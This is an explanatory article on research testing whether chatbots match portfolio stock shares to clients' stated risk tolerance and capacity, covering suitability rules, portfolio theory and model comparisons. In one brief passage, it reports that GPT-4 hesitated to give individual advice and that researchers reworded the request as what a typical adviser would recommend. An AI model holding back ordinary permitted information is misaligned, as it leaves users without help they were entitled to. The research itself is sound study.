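# Do language models match investment advice to a client's stated risk tolerance?

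## Risk profiles, suitability rules and investment advice from chatbots

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can answer questions about how to invest savings, often by suggesting a complete portfolio. Researchers have begun to test whether those portfolios suit the people who ask for them, and in particular whether they match the risk those people say they will accept.

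Much of the research consists of changing how a request describes the client's risk tolerance and recording the effect on the recommended percentage of stocks. For example, a person might write that they are 40, have $60,000 in savings, want to retire at 65 and are comfortable with an average amount of risk, and ask how to divide the money. The chatbot might recommend 60% in stocks, 35% in bonds and 5% in cash. If the person had written "above-average risk" instead, it might have recommended 80% in stocks.

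Many people now ask AI for investment advice. Katanich (2025), in *Personal finance and AI*, reported an survey by the trading platform eToro of 11,000 retail investors (people investing their own money) in 13 countries, in which nearly one in five already used AI tools to make or adjust portfolio decisions. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, found that nearly half of 2,175 investors used generative AI for investing, but they counted any such use, and most of it was gathering and interpreting information. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) reported a finding by the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that more than a quarter of consumers in Britain trust AI for financial advice.

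*Stated risk tolerance* is what a client says about their willingness to accept losses or volatility in pursuit of higher returns. *Risk capacity* is how much loss the client can bear given their income, savings, debts, time horizon and need for cash. Everyday talk about risk conflates the two, but Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, also distinguish the risk a person is willing to take from the risk they are able to take. Someone who enjoys gambling but needs the money for a house deposit next spring has a high tolerance and almost no capacity. The reverse is true of a well-paid official who has large savings and hates losses.

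An *investor profile* is the set of facts about a client, real or invented, that an adviser or model receives. The profile in the request above contains one sentence about tolerance and three facts that bear on capacity (age, savings and retirement date), but nothing about income, debts or a cash reserve. The *stock share* is the percentage of a client's financial assets that the adviser or model recommends putting in stocks and stock funds, here 60%. Researchers usually measure risk exposure this way because stocks fluctuate far more than bonds or cash. The measure is crude because it treats 60% in a single company the same as 60% in a worldwide index fund.

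### From answers to a portfolio

Long before chatbots, financial firms matched portfolios to clients using a short multiple-choice form with points for each answer. The American broker Charles Schwab publishes both the questions and the scoring for its *Investor profile questionnaire*. Cho and colleagues chose it for that reason when they had language models fill in the form themselves.

The first two questions are about the time horizon. A client scores 1 to 10 points for how far off the first withdrawal is, and 0 to 8 for how long the money should last after that. If the total is below 3, the exercise ends there and the suggested portfolio is 60% cash and 40% short-term bonds, however much risk the client would like to take.

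Five further questions produce a risk tolerance score of up to 40. They cover:

- the client's knowledge of investments;
- the amount of risk the client is willing to take (below average, average or above average);
- the kinds of investments the client has owned;
- what the client would do if a stock they held had lost 25% in three months along with the whole market;
- which of five hypothetical plans the client finds most acceptable, from one with an average return of 2.6% and a worst year of −5.1% to one with an average return of 7.2% and a worst year of −25.8%.

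A grid then combines the two scores into one of five categories, from conservative to aggressive. Schwab calls this category an "investor profile", which is narrower than the definition above.

Suppose the 40-year-old fills in the form. Withdrawals start in 25 years and should last for more than eleven, which gives the maximum horizon score of 10 + 8 = 18. The client has limited knowledge of investments, worth 2 points in the version that Sustainable Research and Analysis adapted as *Risk Tolerance Investor Questionnaire* (2025). They accept average risk (4 points), have owned stock funds (6), would do nothing after the 25% fall (5) and prefer the second-safest plan, whose worst year is −10.6% (3). Their risk score is 20. Judging by how Cho and colleagues classify these scores, the client is a moderate investor, but choosing the fourth plan, whose worst year is −21.7%, would raise the risk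 score to 25 and make them moderately aggressive.

Schwab's *Assign a Target Asset Allocation to Your Portfolio* gives a model portfolio for each category. The returns below are hypothetical and cover twelve-month periods between November 1970 and October 2024.

| Category | Stocks | Bonds | Cash | Average year | Worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short term | 0% | 40% | 60% | 5.4% | −5.7% |
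| Conservative | 20% | 50% | 30% | 7.1% | −10.9% |
| Moderately conservative | 40% | 50% | 10% | 8.4% | −15.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | 35% | 5% | 9.4% | −22.8% |
| Moderately aggressive | 80% | 15% | 5% | 10.1% | −30.5% |
| Aggressive | 95% | 0% | 5% | 10.6% | −36.4% |

One changed answer therefore moves this client from 60% to 80% in stocks. In a repeat of the worst year, a $60,000 investment would lose about $13,700 with 60% in stocks and $18,300 with 80%. The client's time horizon can limit the stock share just as much. On the grid, as Sustainable Research and Analysis explains it, a client with a horizon score of 3 or 4 counts as conservative at any risk score up to 18.

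A client's stated willingness to take risk can contribute at most 8 of the 40 points. Knowledge and past holdings can together contribute 14, although neither is a willingness to lose money. The questions don't cover income, savings or debts, so the horizon is the only measure of risk capacity. A person who tells a chatbot that they accept average risk has in effect answered one of the five risk questions, and the model has to ask for the other answers or assume them.

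### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is an online service that automates this procedure. The client fills in a questionnaire, and an algorithm selects a portfolio and usually rebalances it as markets move. According to a guide from Schwab, the company's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, has 81 portfolios in six risk profiles, with stock allocations that ranged from 20% to 94% in April 2025. The same label can mean different allocations even within one company. A "moderate" client of the robo-adviser holds between 42% and 50% in stocks, while the model portfolio for the "moderate" category in the table holds 60%.

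Differences between companies are larger still. Tertilt and Scholz, in *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (2018), examined how robo-advisers assess private investors and found that they translate answers into portfolios in widely different ways. There is therefore no agreed stock share for a moderate investor that could be used to mark a chatbot's answer right or wrong. Stated risk tolerance is also unreliable, because people often answer the same risk question differently when asked again. Schwab acknowledges that traditional measures of risk tolerance have limitations and offers a broader questionnaire to advisers who use its automated portfolios.

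Robo-advisers apply a fixed rule, so identical answers lead to an identical portfolio. *GPT for Financial Advice* (Ankenbrand, Bieri, Reichmuth and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype designed to keep this consistency while adding conversation. GPT-3.5-turbo chatted with the client until it had collected age, wealth and risk appetite, a second process checked that nothing was missing, and a rule table, rather than the language model, then chose the portfolio percentages. The prototype sometimes had trouble with inputs, and an answer such as "zero income" could make the rules fail. An ordinary chatbot has no such table. The model generates the percentages along with the rest of its reply, and rephrasing the same facts can change them.

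### What suitability requires

*Suitability* is the regulatory requirement that a recommendation fit the client's objectives, circumstances and willingness to take risk. In the United States, the wording depends on who gives the advice. Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers brokers. It requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, given that customer's "investment profile" (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*, text current to August 2026). The profile includes risk tolerance, age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon and liquidity needs.

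Investment advisers, who typically charge for advice rather than for trades, instead owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In the *Staff Bulletin* on these duties, SEC staff take the view that the two standards generally lead to substantially similar results. They also say that an adviser who cannot get enough information about a client should generally decline to make a recommendation until they have it. By that standard, a human adviser who received the 40-year-old's message would normally ask about income, debts and other holdings before naming any percentage.

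In February 2017, however, SEC staff issued guidance accepting that robo-advisers may base their advice primarily, or even solely, on an online questionnaire, according to a summary in the National Law Review. A press release (SEC, 2017) described robo-advisers as registered investment advisers that use algorithms, often with limited human interaction. The staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions draw out enough information to support suitable advice. The guidance sets no minimum number of questions, according to a second National Law Review article, so a seven-question form can be enough if the answers support the advice.

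European rules are more detailed about how a firm should ask. The Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to assess suitability first. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) interprets that duty in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), whose text dates from September 2022. The guidelines place risk tolerance under the client's investment objectives and the ability to bear losses under the client's financial situation. A firm has to collect information on both, and a high risk tolerance does not make up for an inability to bear losses.

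ESMA advises firms not to rely unduly on clients' self-assessment, and to avoid it for risk tolerance. A firm should ask how large a loss the client would accept over a given period, rather than whether the client feels comfortable with risk. It should also look for contradictions, such as little investment experience combined with an aggressive attitude to risk, and contact the client to resolve them. Robo-advisers can build such checks into the questionnaire, for instance with an alert when two answers conflict.

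Schwab's form would partly meet the European guidelines if they applied to it. Its questions about a 25% fall and the five plans are close to what ESMA recommends. But its question about below-average, average or above-average risk is the sort of self-rating ESMA warns against, and it is also how people most naturally describe themselves to a chatbot.

### Whether the rules reach a general-purpose chatbot

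As of late 2026, US rules on investment advice mostly did not apply to chatbots from technology companies. Regulation Best Interest applies to brokers, dealers and the people associated with them, so it does not cover a technology company that is none of these, even if its chatbot recommends a portfolio to a retail customer. The Investment Advisers Act is less clear because it defines an adviser by activity, roughly as anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Whether a paid subscription to a general-purpose assistant could meet that definition remains an open question. In February 2026, Brian Daly, the director of the SEC's investment management division, asked the industry how securities law should deal with AI, according to Tunstall of the law firm Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft. By October, the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance,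 according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That message was for advisory firms, which keep all their duties when they use a language model.

The same split exists in the EU. ESMA's guidelines define robo-advice broadly enough to cover any automated system that faces the client, so a bank that used a language model in that role would have to assess suitability in full. But the guidelines bind only authorised firms and their supervisors. Katanich, citing ESMA, reported in October 2025 that no publicly available AI tool was authorised to give investment advice in the EU. ESMA had already told the public in *Using Artificial Intelligence for Investing* (2025) that such tools have no obligation to act in users' best interests or tailor advice to their circumstances, and that users may have no ombudsman to complain to. A footnote leaves the legal classification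 of each service to case-by-case assessment. Personal investment advice is regulated in the EU, so a provider that gives it without authorisation might be breaking the rules rather than falling outside them.

Providers have a reason to say their products are not advisers. OpenAI told Katanich that ChatGPT's training leads it to offer "information without giving definitive advice best left to licensed professionals" on financial decisions. In practice, information and advice are hard to tell apart. Oehler and Horn, whose work Cho and colleagues cite, had already obtained recommendations from ChatGPT for three investor profiles and compared them with the advice of robo-advisers.

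British regulators have so far left the line between regulated and unregulated services where it is. The FCA-commissioned Mills Review, published in July 2026, does not propose to redraw it, according to Brinsa's *Advice Without an Adviser* (2026). In October, an FCA board member said the line was increasingly blurred for AI tools, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026).

In its warning, ESMA also advises people not to share their age, marital status or financial situation with public AI tools, because the tools may not protect the data. But ESMA's own guidelines list these facts among those necessary for a suitability assessment. A user who follows the advice will give the chatbot little more than a sentence about risk, which is not enough to assess how much the user can afford to lose.

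## How strongly advice should respond to risk tolerance in theory

Advisers don't agree on what share of a moderate client's money should be in stocks, but economists have a standard formula for how that share should depend on a person's attitude to risk. Robert Merton published it in 1969, and *Merton Share Derivations* (2024), from the investment firm Elm Wealth, derives it in several ways. The formula assumes the client has only savings, with no job, pension, debts or large upcoming bills. Including these changes the recommended share a great deal.

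### The Merton rule

The client puts a fraction k of their savings in a stock fund and the rest in a safe account. The expected excess return, μ, is how much the fund is expected to beat the safe account by in an average year. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the fund's yearly return, and σ² is the variance. Relative risk aversion, γ, measures how much the client dislikes risk. A client with a γ of 2 would give up about 1% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%. A client with a γ of 4 would give up about 2%, and one with a γ of 8 nearly 4%.

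The derivation then takes five steps.

1. Holding a fraction k in stocks raises the portfolio's expected return by kμ.
2. It also gives the portfolio a variance of k²σ². Doubling the stock share doubles every gain and loss, and variance depends on their squares.
3. To this client, that variance is as bad as losing ½γk²σ² of return. (The expression comes from a quadratic approximation to the client's utility, the value they put on each level of wealth.)
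4. The net benefit of holding stocks is kμ − ½γk²σ².
5. The benefit peaks where a little more stock would add as much risk cost as return, which happens when μ = γkσ².

Solving for k gives the rule:

**stock share = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)**

Suppose stocks are expected to return 5% a year more than the safe account, with a volatility of 18%. The variance is 0.18² = 0.0324. A client with a risk aversion of 4 should hold 0.05 / (4 × 0.0324), or about 39%, in stocks. With a risk aversion of 2 the share is 77%, and with 8 it is 19%. Halving a client's risk aversion doubles the share in stocks, whatever the return and volatility.

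Small departures from the optimum reduce the benefit of holding stocks only slightly. For the client with a risk aversion of 4, holding the optimal 39% in stocks is worth as much as an extra 0.96% of safe return each year, and holding 50% is still worth 0.88%. But at 77%, twice the optimum, the client would do just as well with no stocks.

The time horizon does not appear in the formula. Over ten years the expected excess return is roughly ten times as large as over one year, but so is the variance, so the two cancel. Elm Wealth shows that this holds when returns are independent from one period to the next and the client's relative risk aversion does not change with wealth. Under those assumptions, a client with two years to invest should hold the same share as one with thirty. Questionnaires such as Schwab's, which give the horizon as much weight as all the risk questions together, must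 have some other justification.

### Future earnings and age

One justification is that most clients have future wages as well as savings. Economists call the present value of those wages *human capital*. If the wages are safe, they resemble a bond that pays out every month, so a working client has a large safe holding before investing anything.

In *Practical Finance*, Choi, Liu and Liu (2025) explain that the client applies the Merton share to savings and human capital combined, but has to buy all of the stock with savings. The stock share of savings is therefore the Merton share × (1 + human capital / savings), capped at 100% for people who cannot borrow to invest.

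Under the rule, a client with a risk aversion of 4, $100,000 in savings and $300,000 of safe future earnings should hold 39% of $400,000, or about $154,000, in stocks. That is more than the client has, so all $100,000 should go into stocks. A retiree with the same savings and risk aversion but no future earnings should hold 39% in stocks. The right advice for the two would differ by 61 percentage points even if they answered every question about risk identically.

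| Risk aversion | No future income | $100,000 of future income | $300,000 of future income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 39% | 77% | 100% |
| 8 | 19% | 39% | 77% |

The table gives the stock share for a client with $100,000 in savings. A risk-tolerant retiree and a very cautious worker, in opposite corners of the table, should both hold 77% in stocks. The last column has two identical entries because the worker already holds the maximum stock share at a risk aversion of 4 and can't add more at 2. *Responsiveness*, meaning how much the recommended risk exposure changes when a fact in the investor profile changes, can therefore be zero even when the advice is correct.

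Few retirees belong in the first column, because a state pension is also safe future income. A retiree who expects one should hold more stock than the basic rule implies. In an example by Choi and colleagues, with a risk aversion of 7 and a lower excess return, a 75-year-old with ten times her yearly benefit to invest should hold 44% in stocks. At 99, with almost no payments left, she should hold 17%.

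Wages are also less safe than a bond. People lose jobs and miss promotions, so a cautious person should count uncertain income at less than its expected value. Choi and colleagues solved a standard life-cycle model, in which a person saves and invests from age 22 to at most 100, for 5,103 combinations of assumptions. They then looked for discount rates on future income that made the simple formula reproduce the solutions. In one example, a 55-year-old has $1 million in savings, a risk aversion of 7, a salary of $100,000 until she retires and a pension of $40,000 afterwards. Her income would add up to almost $2.5 million if she lived to 100, but they value it at about $925,000. Counting that amount as wealth raises her stock share from 15.5% to 30%, close to the 33% in the full solution.

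They treat wages as bond-like because the average household's income hardly moves with the stock market. For someone whose income follows the market, they subtract a further term. Suppose the client with $300,000 of future earnings typically lost 3% of their lasting income when stocks fell 10%. Their stock share would drop from the ceiling to about 64%, again with no change in risk tolerance.

Human capital explains why stock shares should usually fall with age. A young worker has decades of wages ahead and little saved, while someone near retirement has few working years left and more saved. According to the lecture notes *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*, models with realistic incomes imply that people should put most of their savings in stocks, since wages and benefits will pay for most of what they consume later. But age alone is a poor guide. In the life-cycle model,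 a fairly risk-averse 45-year-old should hold 100% in stocks until her savings exceed 1.6 times her annual income. Her share falls to 55%, the level given by the familiar rule of holding 100 minus one's age in stocks, only when her savings reach 3.8 times her income.

### Why a label does not fix the number

The rule needs a value of γ, but clients describe their risk tolerance as "moderate" or "7 out of 10". The theory provides no way to convert these answers into γ, and two people with the same tolerance may choose different numbers. The answers to a risk question are also ordered categories rather than equally spaced amounts. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a four-level question from the US Survey of Consumer Finances.

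Solving the rule for risk aversion shows that Schwab's model portfolios can be unevenly spaced. For a client with no future income, and with the same 5% equity premium and 18% volatility, the conservative portfolio (20% stocks) suits a risk aversion of 7.7, and the next four portfolios suit 3.9, 2.6, 1.9 and 1.6. The first step up the scale halves risk aversion and the last reduces it by only a sixth, although both look like a single step on a form. Future earnings also affect which portfolio suits a client. The moderate portfolio (60% stocks) suits a retiree with a risk aversion of 2.6, but it also suits a worker with a risk aversion of 10 whose future earnings are three times their savings. Choi and colleagues describe 10 as the usual upper limit of what economists consider reasonable.

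Even if a client's risk aversion (γ) were known, the right share to hold in stocks would be uncertain, because nobody knows the future excess return. Choi and colleagues measure excess returns in logarithms, which gives slightly lower figures than ordinary percentages. On that measure, US stocks beat safe investments by 6.5% a year between 1926 and 2024, while the hedge fund AQR forecast 1.9% at the end of 2023. With the 18.5% volatility that Choi and colleagues assume and a risk aversion of 4, a client with no future income should hold 60% in stocks if the excess return stays at 6.5%, and 27% if it is 2%. If the client's risk aversion could be anywhere from 4 to 10, the range widens to between 11% and 60%.

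Even so, as long as stocks have a positive expected excess return, a client who is more tolerant of risk should never hold less in stocks than an otherwise identical client who is less tolerant. Theory is much less useful for determining how large the gap between them should be. An adviser who considers the stated answer an unreliable measurement also has a reason to respond to it less, and statisticians have a formula for how much less.

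Some wrong stock allocations do more harm than others. Choi and colleagues measured the harm from several simple rules as a loss of lifetime consumption, averaged over their 5,103 cases. The loss was 2.0% for holding a percentage in stocks equal to 100 minus one's age, and 3.75% for holding a constant 60%. It was 7.9% for never owning stocks and 11.9% for owning only stocks, the latter mainly because of very large losses to very risk-averse people. A chatbot that recommends 50% or 65% in stocks to a moderate client may be wrong without doing much harm, so the evidence against it would have to come from more extreme cases.

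### Risk capacity as a ceiling

Investors in the life-cycle model decide each year how much to spend, and have no mortgages, loans falling due or house deposits. Real clients must make some payments on fixed dates, and a worker can't pay a bill at 36 with wages they will earn at 50. The simplest way to respect both willingness and capacity to take risk, as suitability rules require, is to work out the highest stock share the client is willing to accept and the highest their finances allow, then recommend the lower.

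For example, a 34-year-old with a steady job might describe herself as an aggressive investor but have $60,000 in savings and a $50,000 loan that she must repay in full in two years. She also needs $6,000 as an emergency reserve. Based only on her willingness to take risk, she would get Schwab's model portfolio for aggressive investors, which is 95% stocks. That portfolio lost 36.4% in its worst twelve months. The same loss would leave her with about $38,000, which is about $12,000 less than she needs to repay the loan. The Merton rule with future earnings would not protect her either, because she has three decades of wages ahead and it would therefore put 100% of her savings in stocks.

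Her commitments add up to $56,000, so her capacity for loss is $4,000. If her adviser plans for stocks to halve in value, she can hold at most $8,000 of them, or 13% of her savings. That limit would be the same if she had called herself moderate. Her stated tolerance should make almost no difference to the advice until she has paid off the loan.

The best advice may be to repay the loan early rather than invest the money. If the loan charges 10% interest, the safe account pays 4% and stocks should earn 9%, early repayment gives her a guaranteed 10%, more than she can expect from stocks. Suppose she repays the loan, keeps the $6,000 reserve and invests the remaining $4,000 in stocks. Stocks now make up 40% of a much smaller sum, but she owns half as much stock as the ceiling allowed before. A study that records only the stock share would classify this as riskier advice.

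A ceiling stops a bold client with little capacity from taking too much risk, but it does not push a cautious client with plenty of capacity to take more. This conflicts with the human capital argument, which implies that the very cautious worker in the table should hold 77% of their savings in stocks. An economist would reply that this is only 19% of the worker's total wealth, including future wages. But the client may not have been thinking of total wealth when they stated their risk tolerance. The Survey of Consumer Finances asks about the risk you are "willing to take when you save or make investments", which sounds like a question about savings. Bakshi and colleagues argue that it is up to the client to say how much risk they are willing to take. On that view, a client who refuses all risk should get a low stock share however secure their job, perhaps after the adviser has explained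 what caution will cost.

Researchers also disagree about whether relying heavily on a client's stated risk tolerance is a defect or what portfolio theory implies. The question remains debatable for clients with ample resources. But given the ceiling on how much risk the woman with the loan can take, responding strongly to her word "aggressive" is a mistake under any reasonable assumption about returns.

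### Testing advice without a correct answer

Researchers have no correct portfolio to compare advice against, so they have tested for four properties that good advice should have under a wide range of assumptions. It should shift in the right direction when risk tolerance changes, shift by a defensible amount, account for the client's capacity to take risk, and stay stable when nothing of substance has changed.

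The least demanding test is whether the stock share goes up when the researcher raises a client's stated tolerance and keeps the other facts the same. Cho and colleagues gave models personas with different levels of risk, age, wealth and experience and looked for a matching shift in the answers. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, examined whether the portfolios of 32 models took investors' characteristics into account across 64 profiles. A stock share that falls as tolerance rises is an error under almost any assumptions, so it is strong evidence that the model mishandles risk tolerance. A rise is only weak evidence that the model handles it well, because a move from 60% to 61% also passes. No change is ambiguous for clients whose stock share is already at its maximum.

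Studies have used different benchmarks to judge whether advice responds to risk tolerance by the right amount. Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023), in *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, entered their invented clients into the questionnaire of an American robo-adviser that managed more than $50 billion and compared its portfolios with GPT-4's. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports a comparison with professional advisers. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used the optimum in a life-cycle model as one of their benchmarks. A gap between a chatbot's advice and a benchmark shows an error by the chatbot only if the benchmark is right, and another robo-adviser or another forecast of stock returns could have moved the benchmark by 20 points or more. Evidence of an error is more convincing when several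 benchmarks agree, or when the recommended stock share is outside the range that plausible assumptions support.

To test whether models consider a client's capacity for risk, researchers vary income, debts, savings or time horizon. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, generated 1,000 clients whose characteristics were almost uncorrelated, then measured how well each characteristic predicted the recommended allocation. They argue that this method doesn't require knowing the correct portfolio, because no sound way of choosing one should depend on a single fact about the client. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, which posed the same problem to models in 21 countries, reports that they failed to incorporate the household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it.

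A ceiling on stocks matters only to clients who would otherwise exceed it. A loan due in two years should greatly change the advice to an aggressive client but hardly affect the advice to one who wanted 10% in stocks anyway. The average effect of debt might therefore be modest even if the adviser handled both clients correctly. Paired cases are more informative than averages because the researcher can keep the 34-year-old "aggressive", move her repayment date from two years to thirty, and see whether the stock share rises.

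Testing stability requires even fewer assumptions about good advice. The researcher sends the same request twice, rewords it, or, as Bakshi and colleagues did, replaces a person's answer to the risk question with that person's later answer. If a client whose circumstances haven't changed is told to hold 40% in stocks on Monday and 70% on Thursday, the advice is faulty, whichever figure is better. Repeated answers from real people are harder to interpret than repeated prompts because some people will have changed their minds, and the advice to them should change too. An adviser that recommended 60% to everyone would be perfectly stable, so a steady stock share counts in a model's favour only if the model also responds when a client's risk tolerance or capacity really differs.

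## Experiments that vary the client and compare the recommended portfolios

Most tests of AI advisers change one fact about the client in an otherwise identical request and compare the recommended portfolios. Chatbot replies are partly random, so the same request can produce different replies. Researchers therefore repeat each request or make the comparison for many clients.

Inventing the clients also lets researchers separate facts that usually go together. Real 62-year-olds tend to have more savings and less time to invest than 28-year-olds, so an adviser who recommends fewer stocks for them might be reacting to their age, savings or time horizon. An experiment can include a 62-year-old with thirty years to invest and a 28-year-old with five.

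### GPT-4 and four American savers

Fieberg and colleagues (2023) collected GPT-4's portfolios for 48 invented clients and analysed the portfolios of four, all Americans saving for retirement. Two were 30 years old with 40 years to invest, and two were 60 with five years. In each pair, one client had a high risk tolerance and the other a low one. GPT-4 did not readily give individual investment advice, so the researchers asked what a typical financial adviser would recommend and promised not to treat the reply as personalised.

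When the 30-year-old's risk tolerance was changed from high to low, GPT-4 cut the recommended stock share from 90% to 40%, and the benchmark robo-adviser cut it from 90% to 55%. For the 60-year-old with a high tolerance, GPT-4 recommended 63% in stocks and the robo-adviser 39%. Risk tolerance therefore changed GPT-4's stock share by 50 percentage points and the robo-adviser's by 35, while age and horizon together changed them by 27 and 51 points.

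The contrast is sharper for cautious clients. The table shows each portfolio's market beta, roughly the percentage it moved when stock markets in developed countries moved by 1%. The betas and average returns come from prices between December 2016 and May 2023.

| Client | Beta, GPT-4 | Beta, robo-adviser | Monthly return, GPT-4 | Monthly return, robo-adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30, 40 years, high tolerance | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.73% | 0.48% |
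| Age 30, 40 years, low tolerance | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| Age 60, 5 years, high tolerance | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.45% | 0.17% |
| Age 60, 5 years, low tolerance | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17% | 0.08% |

GPT-4 gave a cautious 60-year-old with five years to invest nearly the same market exposure as a cautious 30-year-old with forty years (0.38 against 0.43). The robo-adviser gave the older client roughly half the exposure it gave the younger one.

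The comparison with the robo-adviser is not quite even, because GPT-4 was given one word about risk, while the robo-adviser used answers to five questions about the client's attitude to risk and past behaviour. The researchers chose the boldest or most cautious answer to each question. They also changed age and horizon together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A "five-year horizon" is also ambiguous for someone saving for retirement, since the money might have to last another twenty-five years after the first withdrawal. Schwab's questionnaire has separate questions about the time until the first withdrawal and the time the money must last after it. A long retirement would be some reason to keep 63% in stocks.

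GPT-4 also favoured American companies. They made up 78% of the stocks in the portfolio for the bold 30-year-old, compared with 50% in the robo-adviser's portfolio and about 60% of the world market. This tendency, which economists call *home bias*, makes a client's returns depend more on one country even if the portfolio's share of stocks stays the same.

### Thirty-two models and the effect of size

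A study of four clients and one model supports only limited conclusions. In February 2025, Fieberg and colleagues published a much larger study. They asked 32 language models for portfolios for each of 64 clients, a total of 2,048 combinations of model and client. The clients differed in risk preference, home country, sustainability preference, gender and investment experience.

The models generally gave suitable advice, taking important client characteristics into account when setting the portfolios' market and risk exposures. Larger models responded more to the client than smaller ones, and foundation models (trained on broad data for general use) responded more than models fine-tuned for a narrower purpose. Larger models and foundation models also produced portfolios that were easier to implement. Some results were consistent with home bias, but the study found no evidence of the gender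 discrimination that other research has found in human advice.

The study treats greater sensitivity to the client as a sign of quality. That is reasonable for a small model that gives nearly everyone the same portfolio, but a model can also respond too strongly. Ross and Lo, for example, say their finding of heavy reliance on stated risk tolerance is consistent with this study, but they consider that reliance a defect. The listed client characteristics also don't include horizon, income, savings, debts or any other measure of risk capacity, so the study doesn't show whether larger models had overcome GPT-4's weak response to the horizon.

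Newer models have since superseded all 32, and they respond strongly to risk tolerance. In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues described each of 100 American households to seven models eleven times, changing only the household's stated willingness to take financial risk, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average recommended stock share rose with willingness in every model, by 5.3 percentage points per step for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 7.8 for Mistral Large 4. It rose by 48 to 72 points between 0 and 10, depending on the model. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, whatever its age, wealth or investment horizon.

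### The same client and different models

An experiment can also compare different advisers on the same clients. Agliata and Hasso (2026), in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 advise the same 1,000 clients in May 2026. Each client had $200,000 to invest and a choice of three index portfolios, with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks and the rest in bonds. The prompt also stated each portfolio's worst historical loss (16%, 34% and 50%, respectively).

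The clients varied in nine ways at once:

- risk tolerance (conservative, moderate or aggressive);
- time horizon (5, 15 or 30 years);
- goal (retirement, a house deposit or education);
- income ($50,000, $120,000 or $300,000);
- age (28, 45 or 62);
- marital status and dependants;
- type of employment;
- gender and ethnicity, which the models could infer only from the client's name.

The researchers drew their 1,000 clients at random from the 17,496 that these levels allow. In this design, called a *conjoint experiment*, the facts vary independently, so a regression can estimate the effect of each one even if no two clients differ in only one fact. The researchers used an ordered logit, which estimates how much a fact changes the odds that a model picks a riskier portfolio when the other facts stay the same.

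Agliata and Hasso tested how much each fact about the client mattered by leaving it out of the regression and measuring how much worse the regression fitted the recommendations. For GPT 5.5, the loss of fit was 7,144 for risk tolerance and 5,493 for the horizon, but only 186 for the goal, 154 for income and 80 for age. Risk tolerance also ranked first and the horizon second for the other two models, far ahead of every other fact. For Claude the two were close, at 4,987 and 4,533.

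The models weighted the investment horizon clearly differently from GPT-4 in the 2023 results. Better models may explain part of the change. The menu of options may also explain part of it, since a model choosing between 30%, 60% and 90% can only respond in large jumps, and the stated historical losses may have emphasized the danger of a short horizon.

The loss of fit ranks the facts by importance but does not measure how many percentage points each one changes the recommended stock share. The ordered logit could not reliably estimate the size of risk tolerance's effect, because in some groups of clients the language models recommended the 30% portfolio to every conservative client. When a fact predicts the outcome perfectly, the estimated effect grows without limit. In those groups, nothing else about a conservative client changed the recommendation. That is appropriate if a client's stated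 willingness to take risk should cap the portfolio's risk, but too rigid if future wages count as wealth.

All three models were fairly consistent with themselves. Each gave the same recommendation on all five attempts for 83% to 92% of clients, and none ever switched a client between the 30% and 90% portfolios. The models agreed less with one another.

| Model | 30% in stocks | 60% in stocks | 90% in stocks | Average stock share | Same answer all five times |
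|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 19.4% | 51% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.1% | 30.8% | 22.1% | 53% | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.8% | 49.8% | 22.4% | 58% | 83.0% |

The models' averages were similar, but their recommendations differed widely for some clients. All three models recommended the same portfolio to 72.9% of clients. GPT and Gemini agreed on 94.2%, so most of the disagreement came from Claude, which chose a riskier portfolio than GPT for 253 clients and a safer one for three. When Claude and GPT differed, Claude usually recommended 60% in stocks and GPT 30%. On a $200,000 investment, that difference puts an extra $60,000 in stocks and raises the worst historical loss from $32,000 to $68,000.

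The regression estimates for a single client can differ widely between models. For a 45-year-old single man with moderate tolerance, a salary of $300,000 and 30 years until he needs the money for retirement, the estimated probability of recommending the 90% portfolio was 4% for GPT, 37% for Gemini and 17% for Claude. The researchers chose him because he was close to the boundary between two portfolios, where differences are largest, so he is not typical.

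Some of the differences between the models' recommendations depend on the client's goal. With the horizon and everything else the same, GPT and Gemini recommended safer portfolios for education than for retirement, but Claude's odds of choosing a riskier portfolio were almost three times as high for education as for retirement. Claude's pattern is hard to justify, because tuition is due on fixed dates, while a retiree can usually spread withdrawals over decades.

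The 21-country study *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found a similar pattern. The advice was nearly uniform across countries, even though the author posed the problem in each country's own language and the explanations mentioned local circumstances. The advice depended more on which model gave it than on where the household lived.

Gender and ethnicity should not affect the portfolio when the financial facts are the same. Agliata and Hasso found that Claude recommended slightly riskier portfolios to women than to otherwise identical men, and that Gemini recommended slightly safer ones to clients with non-White names. Both effects are less certain than they appear, because the researchers counted five replies about the same client as separate observations, although the replies were usually identical. When they reran Gemini with less randomness and one reply per client, the effect of ethnicity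 was in the same direction but no longer statistically detectable.

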